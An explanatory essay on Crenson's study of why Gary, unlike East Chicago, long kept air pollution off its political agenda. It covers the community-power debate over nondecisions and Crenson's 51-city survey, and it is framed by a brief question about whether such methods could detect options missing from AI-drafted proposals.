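# Crenson's study of air pollution as a nonissue, and whether its method could detect issues that AI-drafted options keep from arising

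## What is a nondecision, and how could anyone observe one?

In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), the American political scientist Matthew Crenson examined why many American cities with dirty air never made it a political issue, while others did. He compared Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, and tested his explanation against interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. His answer was largely that a powerful industry can keep a subject out of local politics without doing anything an observer would notice.

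A similar worry arises wherever one party prepares the options and another chooses among them. An option set is the list of courses of action given to those who decide, such as the three sites for a new clinic that staff present to a hospital board. The board may argue about the sites for months and never ask whether the old clinic needs to close at all. An AI-drafted option set is one whose first version an AI system wrote and people then reviewed. Could a comparison like Crenson's, between organizations that use AI drafts and organizations that do not, reveal such an omission? Answering this requires knowing what Crenson was trying to observe and why several of his colleagues thought nobody could observe it.

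### Counting wins in New Haven

Crenson wrote towards the end of a long quarrel over who runs American cities. In *Power* (2005), the social theorist Steven Lukes traces much of it to Floyd Hunter, who in 1953 described a city of half a million people in which a small group settled policy and kept public discussion to the issues it approved of. Studies of this sort often relied on an actor's reputation for power, that is, how influential informed local people say the actor is, rather than what anyone has seen the actor do. Merelman (1968) explains in *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power* that their critics, the "pluralists", replied that a reputation does not guarantee control. The pluralists asked for evidence about actual decisions.

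A study in Seattle supports their point. The researcher used the reputational method and identified a "power structure" of big businessmen. Most of the leading figures on his list favoured a proposed right-to-work law, which would have barred compulsory union membership, but they were afraid to say so in public, and the measure failed.

In 1958, Robert Dahl of Yale University proposed a test for whether a ruling elite exists. The elite must be a well-defined group, and it must regularly get its way in a fair sample of key political decisions where its preferences run against those of any other likely group. Three years later, in *Who Governs?*, he studied decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut. For each decision, he identified whose proposals had won, whose had failed and who had vetoed someone else's. He tabulated these as individual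 successes and defeats, and ranked as most influential the people with the largest share of all the successes. To use invented numbers, if the participants in school decisions had twenty successes between them, a superintendent with nine would rank well above a banker with two.

Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city because different people prevailed in different areas. He also found that public officials, not economic elites, made the major explicit decisions, as Stone and Whelan note in *Through A Glass Darkly*. They add that he left several assumptions largely unexamined, including that the outcomes of decisions indicate who has power.

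The main strength of studying recorded decisions is that other people can check the findings. When two sides want different things, the record shows which one prevailed. But the record covers only matters that came up for decision.

### Keeping matters off the agenda

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticized Dahl on this ground in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). They distinguished two ways A can exercise power over B. In the first, A openly takes part in a decision that goes against B. In the second, A helps to sustain the values and procedures that keep certain issues out of public view, so B never gets a decision on them.

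Bachrach and Baratz found an example in the city Dahl had studied. A citizens' commission on urban renewal, the CAC, neither made proposals nor vetoed those of Mayor Richard Lee, which Dahl took as a sign that it had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz answered that the record would look the same if the CAC were so powerful that Lee, who was good at guessing what it would accept, never brought it anything it would fight. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, objected that the CAC's silence was only one piece of Dahl's evidence, and that by the early 1960s the commission was reputed to be under the mayor's control. He may well have been right about the CAC, but a count of proposals and vetoes would still be the same whether the silent group was weak or feared.

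A block of flats can illustrate the terms used in this dispute. Its residents' association meets once a year, and its agenda is the set of problems that the meeting openly treats as matters to decide. This year, those are the lift and the bicycle shed. Meanwhile, damp in the basement flats is making the tenants there ill. The damp is a nonissue, a problem that does harm but is not on the agenda. Nobody need have kept it off the agenda deliberately; perhaps no one has connected the tenants' coughing with the damp.

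Suppose a tenant writes to ask the meeting to discuss the damp, and the secretary forwards her letter to the managing agent, where it goes no further. This is a nondecision. A nondecision is the outcome of a process that keeps a problem or demand from reaching the agenda, so nobody decides anything about it. If the meeting had debated the damp and voted to leave it alone, that would have been an ordinary decision.

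The association may also have a rule that only owners can propose items, and a general feeling that tenants' complaints are a private matter between them and their landlords. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider used the term "mobilization of bias" for rules, habits and beliefs like these, which favour some issues and exclude others. The owners-only rule can keep damp off the agenda even if whoever wrote it wasn't thinking about damp.

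And the tenant may never write her letter, because she expects her landlord to end her lease if she makes trouble, though the landlord has never said so. This is a case of anticipated reactions, in which people hold back a demand because they expect a powerful party to oppose or punish it, though that party has done nothing.

Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, drew an example from a study of a small American town that the study called Springdale. School administrators there had grievances but kept quiet because they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it traditionally made decisions unanimously, and that people without professional training held the leading posts. As a result, nobody ever had to turn them down. Wolfinger drew a different lesson from the same study. Springdale's village board gave way on particular measures once enough residents had organized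 to support them, because its members feared a rival slate of candidates. Anticipated reactions can therefore make officials responsive as well as keep complainants silent, so a researcher has to find out who is deferring to whom.

In 1963 Bachrach and Baratz applied the word "nondecision" to grievances that never grow into issues calling for a decision. By 1970 they had redefined it as a decision that thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Wolfinger complained that under this definition a decision-maker makes a nondecision every time he wins. In their Baltimore research, Bachrach and Baratz had even counted a business association's support for racial integration as a nondecision, reasoning that it helped keep middle-class and militant black residents divided. Wolfinger's complaint is fair, and the 1963 definition is the better one.

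### Which of the things that did not happen?

In a 1963 passage that Lukes quotes at length, Nelson Polsby, another pluralist, objected mainly that every event has infinitely many alternatives that did not occur, so anyone who studies non-events has to choose among them. A council that does not regulate smoke, for example, also does not build a monorail, ban dogs or abolish the police. Polsby thought it plainly improper for outsiders to choose non-events that the residents themselves do not care about, because that choice would probably prejudice the findings.

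Wolfinger thought that the endless supply of possible nondecisions let the idea suit any ideology. A socialist, for example, will notice the lack of rent control, and a libertarian the lack of a tax cut. Wolfinger's other objection is harder to answer. If people don't behave as a researcher's theory predicts they would when left to themselves, he saw no way to tell whether power has stopped them or the theory is wrong about what they want.

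Polsby offered his own test, suggesting that the significant non-events might be the outcomes that a significant number of people in the community wanted and did not get. In the block of flats, an observer could ask the residents. If forty out of sixty want the damp treated and the meeting has never taken it up, the observer has not invented the omission.

This is a good test as far as it goes, but Polsby added that the New Haven method had a reasonable chance of capturing such outcomes in so far as people explicitly pursued them. That is a large concession, because the tenant who fears for her lease is not explicitly pursuing anything. A confidential survey might find her. Bachrach and Baratz made a similar point in answering the charge that a nondecision is a non-event and so unobservable. They granted that nobody can see the nondecision itself, but argued that a researcher can see the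 latent issue and the rules and beliefs that bear on it, and can use these to study the process.

Neither approach helps with a tenant who has no grievance because she assumes that's just how basements are. In 1970 Bachrach and Baratz wrote that where there is no conflict, open or covert, one must presume consensus, and they left it to philosophers to decide whether that consensus is genuine. Wolfinger claimed in 1971, the year Crenson's book appeared, that no scholar, including Bachrach and Baratz, had done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions.

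### Lukes's two requirements

Lukes took up the problem in a 1974 essay, which *Power* reprints. He called Dahl's view of power one-dimensional because it covers only open conflict between stated preferences. He called Bachrach and Baratz's view two-dimensional because it added control over the agenda and the grievances of people who get no hearing. Lukes argued for a three-dimensional view, which also includes cases where people have no grievance because power has shaped what they want or can imagine. In these cases, there is a latent conflict between the interests of the powerful and what those people would want if they were able to choose.

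Polsby had already warned that an analyst who may assign "real" interests to other people can attribute every disagreement to their false consciousness, so that no evidence could ever prove the analyst wrong. Lukes replied that the people concerned must identify their own interests, choosing under conditions of relative autonomy and independently of the power in question. He also pointed out that the pluralists had concluded that no power was exercised because its exercise was hard to show, which does not follow.

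If A has exercised power over B, then, among other things, B would otherwise have thought or acted differently. When the two are in open conflict, this is easy to show, because B was demanding something else and lost. When there is no open conflict, Lukes requires the researcher to justify the relevant counterfactual, a claim about what people would have raised or done without the alleged power, and to identify the mechanism by which A prevented it. Anyone who blames the landlord for the tenants' silence about the damp has to give reasons for thinking that they would have spoken up under a different landlord, and has to explain how this one kept them quiet, perhaps through leases that he renews each year as he pleases.

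Lukes allowed even inaction to count as a mechanism of power, if its consequences can be specified. The powerful party may be unaware of its effect, as long as it could have found out. On his account, a company that markets a dangerous drug without trying to find out whether it is dangerous exercises power over the public, but cigarette companies did not exercise such power before anyone thought smoking might be harmful.

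As evidence for the counterfactual, Lukes looked first to moments when power weakens, as in Czechoslovakia in 1968, and to what people do when they see a chance to escape it. At various times, large numbers of Untouchables, the people at the bottom of the Indian caste system, converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which proclaimed equality. These conversions count against the view, common among outsiders, that high and low castes share the system's values. Lukes admitted that such evidence is never conclusive.

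Researchers can also estimate the counterfactual with a matched comparison, using cases chosen to be alike except in the suspected cause. In the example, the match would be a second block of the same age, with similar tenants and equally wet walls, but with secure leases. If the tenants there put the damp on the agenda within a year, their conduct gives an estimate of what the silent tenants would have done without the fear of eviction. In Crenson's study, East Chicago, which regulated its air in 1949, is the match for Gary, which did so only in 1962. Lukes thought that Crenson had met both requirements.

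The comparison also weakens Polsby's objection. The researcher no longer has to choose one non-event from an infinite number, because people in a similar place have already singled one out by making it an issue. Even Wolfinger mentioned in a footnote another scholar's suggestion that comparative analysis might identify a particular locality's non-events.

The comparison works only under two conditions. First, records independent of the agenda, such as pollution readings, complaints or incident logs, must show that the problem exists. Otherwise the silence in the first block may only mean that its walls are dry. Second, the match has to be close. If the second block has a retired surveyor as chair, residents may have raised the damp because of him rather than because of their leases.

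Lukes distinguishes between making a difference to a result and being one of several causes, each sufficient to produce it, which further complicates the comparison. Suppose that fear of the landlord and the owners-only rule would each have kept the damp off the agenda. Then the damp will also stay off the agenda in a block with secure leases and the same rule. The comparison will show no effect of the leases, although the fear was real and would have been enough by itself. A difference between two places also doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it. The researcher has to use interviews and documents in each place to find out who kept quiet and whose reaction they had in mind.

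## Why did East Chicago regulate its air in 1949 and Gary only in 1962?

Crenson wanted to explain political inactivity, so he needed a city that had not acted and some reason to think it could have. Gary's air was filthy after the Second World War, yet the city passed no ordinance (a local law) to control it until 1962. Neighboring East Chicago had passed one in 1949. Most of the details below about the two cities' politics come from Lukes, whose summary cites pages in Crenson's book.

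### Two steel cities on one lake shore

Gary and East Chicago both lie on Lake Michigan, close to Chicago, and share the same weather and state legislature, so neither weather nor state law can explain why East Chicago acted thirteen years before Gary. Ignorance of the remedy can't explain it either, because from 1949 Gary's politicians had an example in the neighboring city.

Lukes reports that the two cities were equally polluted and had similar populations. He must mean similar in the kind of people who lived there, since Gary was much larger. Crenson also studied other cities and found that neither pollution levels nor the social make-up of the population could by themselves explain why some cities dealt with dirty air and others did not.

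Lukes gives no smoke readings for either city, and the figures available elsewhere cover the whole district. The Encyclopedia of Chicago lists northern Lake County, Indiana, which contains both cities, among the most polluted parts of metropolitan Chicago in the 1960s. In 1969 a local newspaper ranked the surrounding Calumet Region eleventh in the United States for air pollution, according to the Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"* (2018). These rankings leave little doubt that the problem was real, but they can't show that the two cities were equally dirty in 1949, so readers have to rely on Crenson for that claim.

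The wind also carries smoke across the city line, so residents of the two cities probably breathed much the same air, and neither council could clean its own air alone. By the 1960s East Chicago had had its ordinance for more than a decade, but the district was still among the dirtiest in the area. Crenson's comparison can explain why a city made pollution a political matter, but whether its air then improved is a separate question.

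Both cities had large steel industries. Greer's *Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters* (1974) gives Gary a population of 175,000 and describes U.S. Steel's Gary Works as the country's largest integrated steel complex, able to make eight million tons a year. According to Inside Climate News' *Industrial Plants in Gary and Other Environmental Justice Communities Are Highlighted*, about 30,000 people worked at the mill half a century ago, a number equal to about a sixth of Gary's population. East Chicago's steel capacity was at least 8.6 million tons at its peak in 1978. All these figures date from a decade or more after Gary's ordinance, so they give only a rough idea of the two cities in 1949.

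East Chicago had several steel companies, including Inland, Youngstown and Republic, as well as oil refineries and chemical factories. U.S. Steel eventually had operations there too, so Gary was unusual in depending so heavily on one company, not in having U.S. Steel as an employer.

| | East Chicago | Gary |
|---|---|---|
| Air pollution ordinance | 1949 | 1962 |
| Air pollution | Equal to Gary's, according to Lukes | Equal to East Chicago's, according to Lukes |
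| Population | Socially similar to Gary's, but smaller | Socially similar to East Chicago's; 175,000 in the early 1970s |
| Steel capacity | At least 8.6 million tons a year (1978 peak) | 8 million tons a year (early 1970s) |
| Steel employers | Several companies | U.S. Steel dominant |
| Party organization | Not strong when the ordinance passed | Strong |

### East Chicago acts

Lukes says much less about East Chicago than about Gary. He says that it passed its ordinance in 1949, had several steel companies and lacked a strong party organization at the time.

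East Chicago's 1949 date fits a growing national concern about air pollution. In late October 1948, a layer of warm air trapped the fumes from a zinc works and a wire plant over Donora, Pennsylvania, for several days. Twenty people died, and more than 6,000 of the town's 14,000 residents had trouble breathing. In May 1950, a national technical conference listed open-hearth steel furnaces among the sources of harmful emissions. By November, the American Planning Association's *Air Pollution Control* was telling planners that the subject had aroused much popular interest.

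The deaths at Donora may have helped East Chicago's ordinance to pass, although the only evidence is the timing. They make Gary's inaction more puzzling, because U.S. Steel owned both Donora plants. Gary's residents had at least as much cause for alarm as their neighbours, so alarming news alone does not seem to have been enough to make dirty air an issue.

Having several companies probably made it easier for East Chicago's politicians to act. A council member who proposed a smoke rule might annoy all the companies, but no single firm could claim that the city would collapse without it, since the others would remain if it left. A rule that covered every mill in the city also would not have put any mill at a disadvantage against its local competitors. Lukes doesn't spell out these steps, but they are the most likely explanation of how the number of companies could have mattered.

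### Years of silence in Gary

U.S. Steel came to Gary before there was a city. Greer writes that before 1906 the area consisted of two hunting clubs for wealthy Chicagoans. Elbert Gary, the company's chairman, chose the site partly for its price, its transport links and a friendly state legislature. The company's engineers extended the shore into Lake Michigan with landfill and built the city's waterworks, which drew water from three miles out through a tunnel under the mill. They planned the waterworks for a city of 200,000, and Gary did not need a second one until the mid-1960s. In 1950, a resident probably lived on U.S. Steel's wages, directly or indirectly.

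For a long time, nobody in Gary made dirty air an issue. Lukes gives no dates for this first stage. On Crenson's account, U.S. Steel's reputation for power was enough to prevent the issue from arising, through anticipated reactions. Someone who might have proposed a smoke ordinance expected the company to oppose it, decided that a quarrel was not worth it, and dropped the idea. U.S. Steel did not have to threaten anyone or even know about the idea.

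Officials elsewhere in the district described more ordinary pressure from companies. The Indiana Historical Bureau recounts that in 1969 Carl Weigand, an acting chief of air pollution control, was trying to deal with a smelter at Hammond-Whiting that had what he called a "stink problem". He said that sometimes a company had only to call a councilman or city hall and mention that "we could move this operation", and nobody would enforce the rules. Such a call is hard to trace, but someone who knows about it may talk to a reporter. If Crenson is right, U.S. Steel did not need to make the call. Dahl's method would have found no proposal or veto in Gary, and so no influence by the company.

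Greer found a "tacit fear" in a later Gary city administration that pressure over water pollution might drive U.S. Steel away. He thought the fear had some basis, because the cost of pollution controls often influenced which older mills managers closed. People in Gary may well have had the same fear in the 1950s, though a later administration's worries are only indirect evidence of it.

A reputation for power can mislead a researcher, as it did in Seattle, but it has real effects when residents believe it too. If everyone in Gary believed that U.S. Steel would defeat a smoke ordinance, nobody would propose one, and the belief would go untested whether or not it was true. Crenson could therefore argue that a "mere reputation for power, unsupported by acts of power" was enough to keep the issue from emerging.

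Crenson also thought that a city's political institutions affect which complaints people turn into demands. A woman may be sick of finding soot on her washing without thinking of it as something the council could deal with. If her city's politics consists of jobs, contracts and favours, she has little reason to connect the soot with the council. Crenson moves towards Lukes's third dimension here, because the woman has formed no demand that anyone could suppress.

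That makes the counterfactual harder to establish. Lukes thinks it is easy enough in Gary's case, because people would rather not be poisoned. But he assumes that they could have had cleaner air without losing their jobs, and a steelworker in Gary could not be sure of that. East Chicago's residents also depended on steel, and their city regulated smoke anyway. The city's steel capacity did not peak until 1978, nearly thirty years after the ordinance. The ordinance may have been too lenient to cost the mills much, but it did not drive the steel industry out.

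According to Greer, water pollution first became a public issue in Gary during the mayoral campaign of 1967, although the mill had been emptying its waste into the Grand Calumet River for sixty years. The river carried the waste into Lake Michigan west of the city, and the current then took it away from Gary's intake and towards Chicago's. Much of the harm therefore fell on people elsewhere, which gave Gary's residents a reason to neglect the river that they did not have for the air. Air pollution was worst close to the mill, and Greer says that even a casual traveller could see it.

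### Asking the company

Some residents eventually campaigned for an ordinance, but they failed for several years. The activists remembered that U.S. Steel would not say where it stood, whereas Lukes says that the company "thwarted" their attempts, which suggests that it fought them.

One of them later recalled that the executives listened with sympathy, told him how bad the dirty air was and would "pat you on the head", but the company neither supported nor opposed an ordinance. He wished it had put up a fight, because then "something might have been accomplished".

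Open opposition from U.S. Steel might have helped the activists, although campaigners are usually glad when the biggest employer in town doesn't oppose them. If the company had announced that a limit on furnace smoke would cost it several million dollars and that it would fight the proposal, the activists could have disputed the figure or offered a longer deadline. The newspapers would have had a quarrel to report, and residents who had thought little about smoke might have resented being bullied. Council members would have found it harder to avoid taking a side.

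An executive who agrees that the smoke is terrible gives campaigners no figures to dispute and no refusal to publicize. A cautious council member can say for years that he is waiting to hear the company's view. Meanwhile, the campaign has to keep its volunteers interested in a dispute that the company won't join.

Avoiding a fight also protected U.S. Steel's reputation, because a defeat would have shown everyone in Gary that the company could lose. Without a fight, a researcher using Dahl's method would have had no company victory to record.

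Treating inaction as a way of exercising power is difficult because plenty of people and businesses in Gary did nothing about the air, and a baker who took no stand on smoke did not thereby keep it off the agenda. U.S. Steel's silence mattered only if activists and officials were unwilling to go ahead without knowing what the company thought. A researcher can investigate this by asking the people who might have acted whose opinion they were waiting for. The activist considered the company's evasiveness a decisive reason the early attempts failed.

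He was looking back on a campaign that had gone badly, and he may have been wrong about what a fight would have achieved, since the company might have won. His memory of how the executives behaved is better evidence than his guess about what would have happened if they had behaved differently. Crenson himself concluded only that what U.S. Steel did not do was "probably" more important to the issue than what it did.

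By this stage, the company could not claim the ignorance that might have excused it on Lukes's account, because its executives had heard the complaint in person and agreed with it.

### The ordinance of 1962

Gary took up the issue largely because the state or federal government might otherwise have stepped in. Lukes doesn't say exactly what the threat was, but such a threat would have changed the city's options. Until then, the choice had been between a local ordinance and no rule at all. Once an outside government might act, doing nothing could leave the city with a rule somebody else had written, so even a council that was nervous about U.S. Steel might prefer to write its own.

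The outside pressure fits Crenson's explanation, because officials in Washington did not depend on the Gary Works for their city's prosperity and so had less reason to worry about what U.S. Steel would think. But because of that pressure, we can't infer from the events of 1962 whether or when Gary would have acted on its own.

According to Crenson, U.S. Steel then influenced the content of the ordinance, again without acting. The people who drafted it could work out what the company was likely to accept. This influence is even easier to miss than the earlier silence, because the city has made a decision. A count of successes and defeats would record a success for the activists and none for the company.

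Lukes, though, slightly overstates the evidence he quotes. He says that U.S. Steel achieved all this without acting or entering the political arena, but Crenson says only that it "seldom intervened directly" in the policymakers' deliberations. If company representatives did sometimes intervene, some of the ordinance's content may have come from ordinary lobbying, which a pluralist could have observed and counted.

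To show that expectations about U.S. Steel's reaction shaped Gary's ordinance, a researcher also needs some idea of what the ordinance would otherwise have required. East Chicago's ordinance is one possible guide, but it was thirteen years old by then, and what people expected from pollution control may have changed. An early draft would be better evidence if it contained a requirement that somebody later removed because U.S. Steel would not like it. A drafter who remembered leaving out a requirement for that reason would be better still.

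### One company and a strong party

Crenson thought U.S. Steel's dominance was only part of the explanation. Gary also had a strong party organization, and he thought the leaders of such organizations had little to gain from clean air.

American party machines relied on benefits they could give to particular people. A ward leader could find a supporter's son a city job or help a loyal contractor win work. Clean air is a collective good. If anyone in the city has it, everyone does, including people who voted for the other side, so a party leader can't hand it out as a reward.

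The costs of clean air fall on far fewer people than the benefits do. A steel company that has to fit new equipment to its furnaces has good reason to resist, while each resident may gain too little from cleaner air to spend time campaigning for it. A party leader who takes up the cause therefore risks offending a few powerful firms to help many people who may give him no credit. He may choose to focus on other issues even if no company is paying him.

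A strong party organization can also make it harder for anyone else to raise the issue. If its leaders largely decide who sits on the council, a campaigner they ignore has few other ways to get the council to consider the issue. East Chicago had no strong party organization when it passed its ordinance, so an individual politician or a group of residents may have been freer to act. Lukes's description refers to the time of the ordinance, and it may not have been true for long.

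Comparing the two cities can't show how much each of these conditions mattered, because Gary had both a dominant company and a strong party, and East Chicago had neither. Gary might have acted in 1949 if its party organization had been weaker, or U.S. Steel's reputation might have kept the city silent regardless. To separate the two conditions, Crenson needed cities where industry seemed powerful but the parties were weak, and cities where the reverse was true. He looked for them in interviews with political leaders from 51 cities.

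## What did the survey of 51 cities show?

Crenson developed his hypotheses by studying Gary and East Chicago, so it was not surprising that they fitted those cities. Any two cities differ in many ways, and a researcher who already knows which one acted first can usually find a difference that seems to explain it. A fair test needed other cities, and enough of them that one stubborn mayor or one bad winter of smog could not decide the result.

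Lukes reports the results of the 51-city test in about a page. He gives the direction of each finding but no correlations, scales or list of what Crenson held constant, so readers cannot tell from his account how strong the relationships were.

### The cities and the people interviewed

In his preface, Crenson thanks the sociologists Peter Rossi and Robert Crain for making the data collection possible, and says Crain's part in it was far more important than his own. He also thanks staff at the National Opinion Research Center, a survey organization.

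*Comparative Study of Community Decision-Making* (Clark, 2008) describes an archived set of interviews that is very probably the same survey. It also covers 51 cities and includes air pollution control among its subjects, although the description does not mention Crenson. The cities lie in 22 states and had between 50,000 and 750,000 people, which excludes the largest cities, such as New York and Chicago. Interviewers spoke to eight prominent people in each city, or about 400 in all. The eight included the mayor, the president of the Chamber of Commerce, the chairmen of both parties, a labor leader, a leading newspaper editor or publisher, and the president of the largest bank.

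Neither Lukes nor Clark says when the interviews took place. The questions covered anti-poverty programs, which suggests a date after the federal government began its War on Poverty in 1964. If so, the interviews came after Gary had passed its ordinance, when air pollution was already becoming a national subject. Interviews that late could show which cities were paying attention to dirty air in the 1960s, but not why Gary had ignored it in 1950.

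Clark's list includes Gary and its neighbor Hammond but not East Chicago, so the survey could not repeat the original comparison. Gary was also one of the cities used to test an explanation that Crenson had drawn partly from Gary, though one city in 51 is unlikely to have changed the results much.

The cities include Pittsburgh and Birmingham, both steel cities, as well as Palo Alto and St. Petersburg. This variety is useful because a study of steel towns alone would have had few places where industry was weak. But if nobody in a seaside town talks about smoke, the most likely reason is that there isn't much, and a problem that does no harm is not a nonissue. Crenson therefore needed to know how dirty each city's air was before he could draw conclusions from a lack of discussion there.

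Lukes does not say how Crenson measured pollution, but readings did exist. Moody and Humphrey, in *Air Quality, Environment and Metropolitan Community Structure*, used 1957 to 1961 figures from the National Air Sampling Network, a federal system that measured the solid and liquid particles suspended in city air. Such readings document dirty air whether or not a city's council ever discusses it.

Lukes also does not say how Crenson scored the prominence of the issue or industry's reputation for power. One simple way would be to count the answers of the eight informants in each city. If six recalled a public argument about smoke in one city and only one did in another, the issue would count as more prominent in the first. A similar count could show how many informants named industry among the most influential forces in town. Using eight people guards against one person's poor memory or private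 grudge.

It does not guard against a belief that affects both answers. A newspaper editor who believes the mills run his city may also be quick to say that nobody there dares to mention smoke. If Crenson took both scores from the same people, beliefs like this could explain some of the connection between them.

The informants were also all prominent people, well placed to know what the city was arguing about, so interviews with them can measure the agenda. But they were badly placed to know what a furnace worker's family said at home, and finding out how many residents minded the smoke would have taken a survey of residents.

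### Does dirtier air get more attention?

Crenson found that neither low pollution nor the makeup of the population was enough by itself to explain why a city neglected air pollution. Both could still have mattered somewhat, since residents who were poorer or less educated may have had more urgent concerns. But some dirty cities paid less attention to pollution than one would expect from their air.

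In 1961, attention to dirty air had probably not yet done much to clean it. Moody and Humphrey included each area's pollution control budget for that year among the possible influences on its air and found no significant effect, apparently because the budgets were too small to matter. If dirty cities had already taken up the issue, passed strict rules and cleaned their air before anyone measured it, the connection between pollution and attention would have seemed weaker than it was.

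*Community Concern for Pollution* (Cutter, 1981), a later study of 22 communities in the Chicago area, found that measured pollution influenced how concerned people were. It also found high concern among poor and minority residents, contrary to earlier work that had treated such concern as a trait of the white suburban middle class.

Cutter's result is compatible with Crenson's because she measured concern and he measured political attention. If both are right, people who breathe dirty air worry about it, but their concern often fails to reach the political agenda, which is the gap Crenson wanted to explain. But her study came a decade after his book, when Americans had heard far more about pollution, so residents of the same communities may have been less concerned in the 1960s.

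### Where industry seemed powerful

Crenson's main finding was that the pollution issue "tends not to flourish in cities where industry enjoys a reputation for power". He had argued that in Gary, residents' beliefs about U.S. Steel were enough to keep them quiet. The survey suggests that something similar happened in cities with other industries and histories.

Researchers usually express the strength of a tendency like this as a correlation, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 or −1 when one perfectly predicts the other. With 51 cities, a correlation has to be about 0.28 in size before chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in twenty, which is the usual standard. At that size, industry's reputation would account for only about 8 percent of the differences in attention between cities. If Crenson applied that standard, his "tends" could describe a relationship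 this weak or a much stronger one.

It also matters whether Crenson compared cities with equally dirty air, because factories both pollute the air and give industry influence. Across 117 metropolitan areas, Moody and Humphrey found more suspended particles where there was more manufacturing. In a smaller set of areas, they found more sulfates, a corrosive pollutant, where more people worked in blast furnaces and steel mills. Cities where industry seemed powerful therefore probably had dirtier air than other cities.

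Cities with powerful industry had dirtier air but gave the problem less attention. If dirty air makes people complain, this strengthens Crenson's case, because a comparison that did not account for pollution levels would understate how much industry's reputation suppressed the issue.

But dirty air may also discourage people from taking part in politics. In *Air Pollution's Impact on Political Participation in the U.S.*, Hunnicutt and Henderson (2023) find that it does, because it threatens people's health and makes collective action harder. Some of the silence in industrial cities could therefore come from the pollution itself, even if nobody feared the company. Their paper covers participation in general, in a later period, so it cannot show that this happened in Crenson's cities. It is still a good reason to compare cities with similar air, and Lukes does not say whether Crenson did so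 at this stage.

### Where industry kept quiet

Crenson also found that the issue of dirty air was likely to do worse where industry said nothing about it. This fits the remark by the activist in Gary who wished that U.S. Steel had put up a fight.

This finding is the easiest to explain with cause and effect reversed. A company has little reason to make statements about smoke in a city where nobody has mentioned it. Once a council member proposes an ordinance, reporters call the mill and its managers have to respond. Industry would then speak out only in cities where pollution was already being discussed, even if its silence elsewhere had no effect on anybody.

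Interviews done at a single time cannot easily separate these two explanations, but knowing when events happened would help. A researcher could take only the cities where somebody had already proposed a smoke rule, note whether the companies responded in the following months, and see which proposals survived the next few years. If proposals failed more often where the companies had stayed silent, the activist's complaint would have much better support. In Gary the order of events is at least partly known, since campaigners approached U.S. Steel and got no answer before their early efforts failed.

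### The exception for strong parties

Strong party organizations also generally made air pollution less likely to become an issue. Crenson gave the same explanation he had given for Gary, that clean air offers a party nothing it can hand to particular supporters. But where industry had a reputation for power, a strong party made the issue more likely to arise.

Lukes explains this only briefly, saying that such a party will seek to "purchase industrial influence". He seems to mean that party leaders act as brokers, collecting favors from some people and passing them on to others who can help the leaders. A powerful company has much to give, including jobs for the party's supporters, campaign money and a good word with other businessmen. To get these things, the party needs something to offer in return.

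A party boss could use a proposed smoke ordinance to bargain with a company. Once he lets the proposal go forward, he can offer to extend the deadline, relax the limit or have the proposal quietly dropped in committee. He may not care about the air, but the subject is now on the agenda, and others can take it up.

The bargain requires both a strong party and influential industry. If industry has little influence, the boss gains nothing by bargaining for it, and he again has no reward for taking up clean air. If the party is weak, its leader can't promise to soften or stop an ordinance, so the company has no reason to deal with him.

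Suppose there were ten cities of each kind, and count those in which dirty air became an issue. These invented figures follow Crenson's pattern:

| | Weak party | Strong party |
|---|---|---|
| Industry not thought powerful | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Industry thought powerful | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

In the top row, a strong party costs the issue three cities. In the bottom row, it gains one. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one condition depends on another. If *I* is 1 where industry seems powerful and 0 elsewhere, and *P* is 1 where the party is strong and 0 elsewhere, the number of cities with an issue is

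7 − 5*I* − 3*P* + 4*IP*.

The effect of a strong party is −3 when *I* is 0 and −3 + 4 = +1 when *I* is 1. Crenson's exception holds only if the last term is positive and large enough to reverse the party's usual effect.

An exception of this kind is harder to establish than an overall tendency because it depends on only part of the sample. If industry seemed powerful in half the cities, the finding that strong parties helped the issue there comes from about 25 cities. With that few cities, a correlation would have to reach about 0.40 to meet the usual standard of statistical significance. Reclassifying two or three cities might be enough to remove the exception.

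### What this means for Gary

Gary belongs in the bottom right of the table, since U.S. Steel had an enormous reputation for power and the city had a strong party. According to the survey, such a city should have been more likely to take up dirty air than one where a company had the same reputation but the party was weak. Yet the explanation of the two cities counts Gary's strong party among the reasons for its not taking up the issue. Lukes gives the explanation and the exception on successive pages without remarking on the conflict.

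The invented figures show how much of the original explanation can still hold. Weakening Gary's party alone would lower the issue's chances from three in ten to two in ten. Weakening U.S. Steel's reputation for power alone would raise them to four in ten. If the company no longer seemed powerful, weakening the party as well would raise them further, to seven in ten.

On this reading, East Chicago's lack of a strong party may help explain why it acted, but Gary's strong party does not explain Gary's inaction. The argument also assumes that East Chicago's industry had no great reputation for power. Lukes says only that the city had several steel companies, and several large companies can be as intimidating as one. If residents feared them, the lack of a strong party would have made action less likely, and East Chicago's decision to act would also need explaining.

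Crenson could defend his account of Gary by saying that a tendency across 51 cities need not hold in every one. U.S. Steel may also have been so dominant that party leaders did not dare to start the bargaining. Or perhaps they could use the issue only after somebody else had raised it, as happened when state or federal action became a threat. An ordinance written to suit U.S. Steel would also fit a bargain between party and company, although Lukes mentions no evidence of one. Any of these might be true, but each is added to rescue the explanation, and the survey does not test them. It is safer to attribute Gary's silence mainly to U.S. Steel and leave the party's role uncertain.

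### Growth and smoke

In Crenson's survey, cities where business and industrial development was a local concern tended to ignore dirty air. He thought this reflected a wider pattern in which an issue's chances depend on what else is on the agenda. A city that had begun to argue about one collective issue, meaning one that concerns benefits everyone shares, was more likely to take up another.

This gives people a way to keep a subject off the agenda without mentioning it. For example, a Chamber of Commerce might spend two years campaigning for new factories, persuading the newspaper to run a series on jobs and the council to set up a development committee. A resident who then wants to propose a smoke ordinance may decide to wait because she would seem to be working against the whole town, even though the Chamber has never taken a position on smoke. As Crenson put it, by "promoting one political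 agenda item, civic activists may succeed in driving other issues away".

By contrast, the pluralist Dahl believed that the variety of winners in New Haven all but guaranteed that any dissatisfied group would find someone to speak for it. If each issue rises and falls for its own reasons, people can raise a complaint about smoke whatever the city is doing about factories, but when issues are linked, success on one can keep another from being raised.

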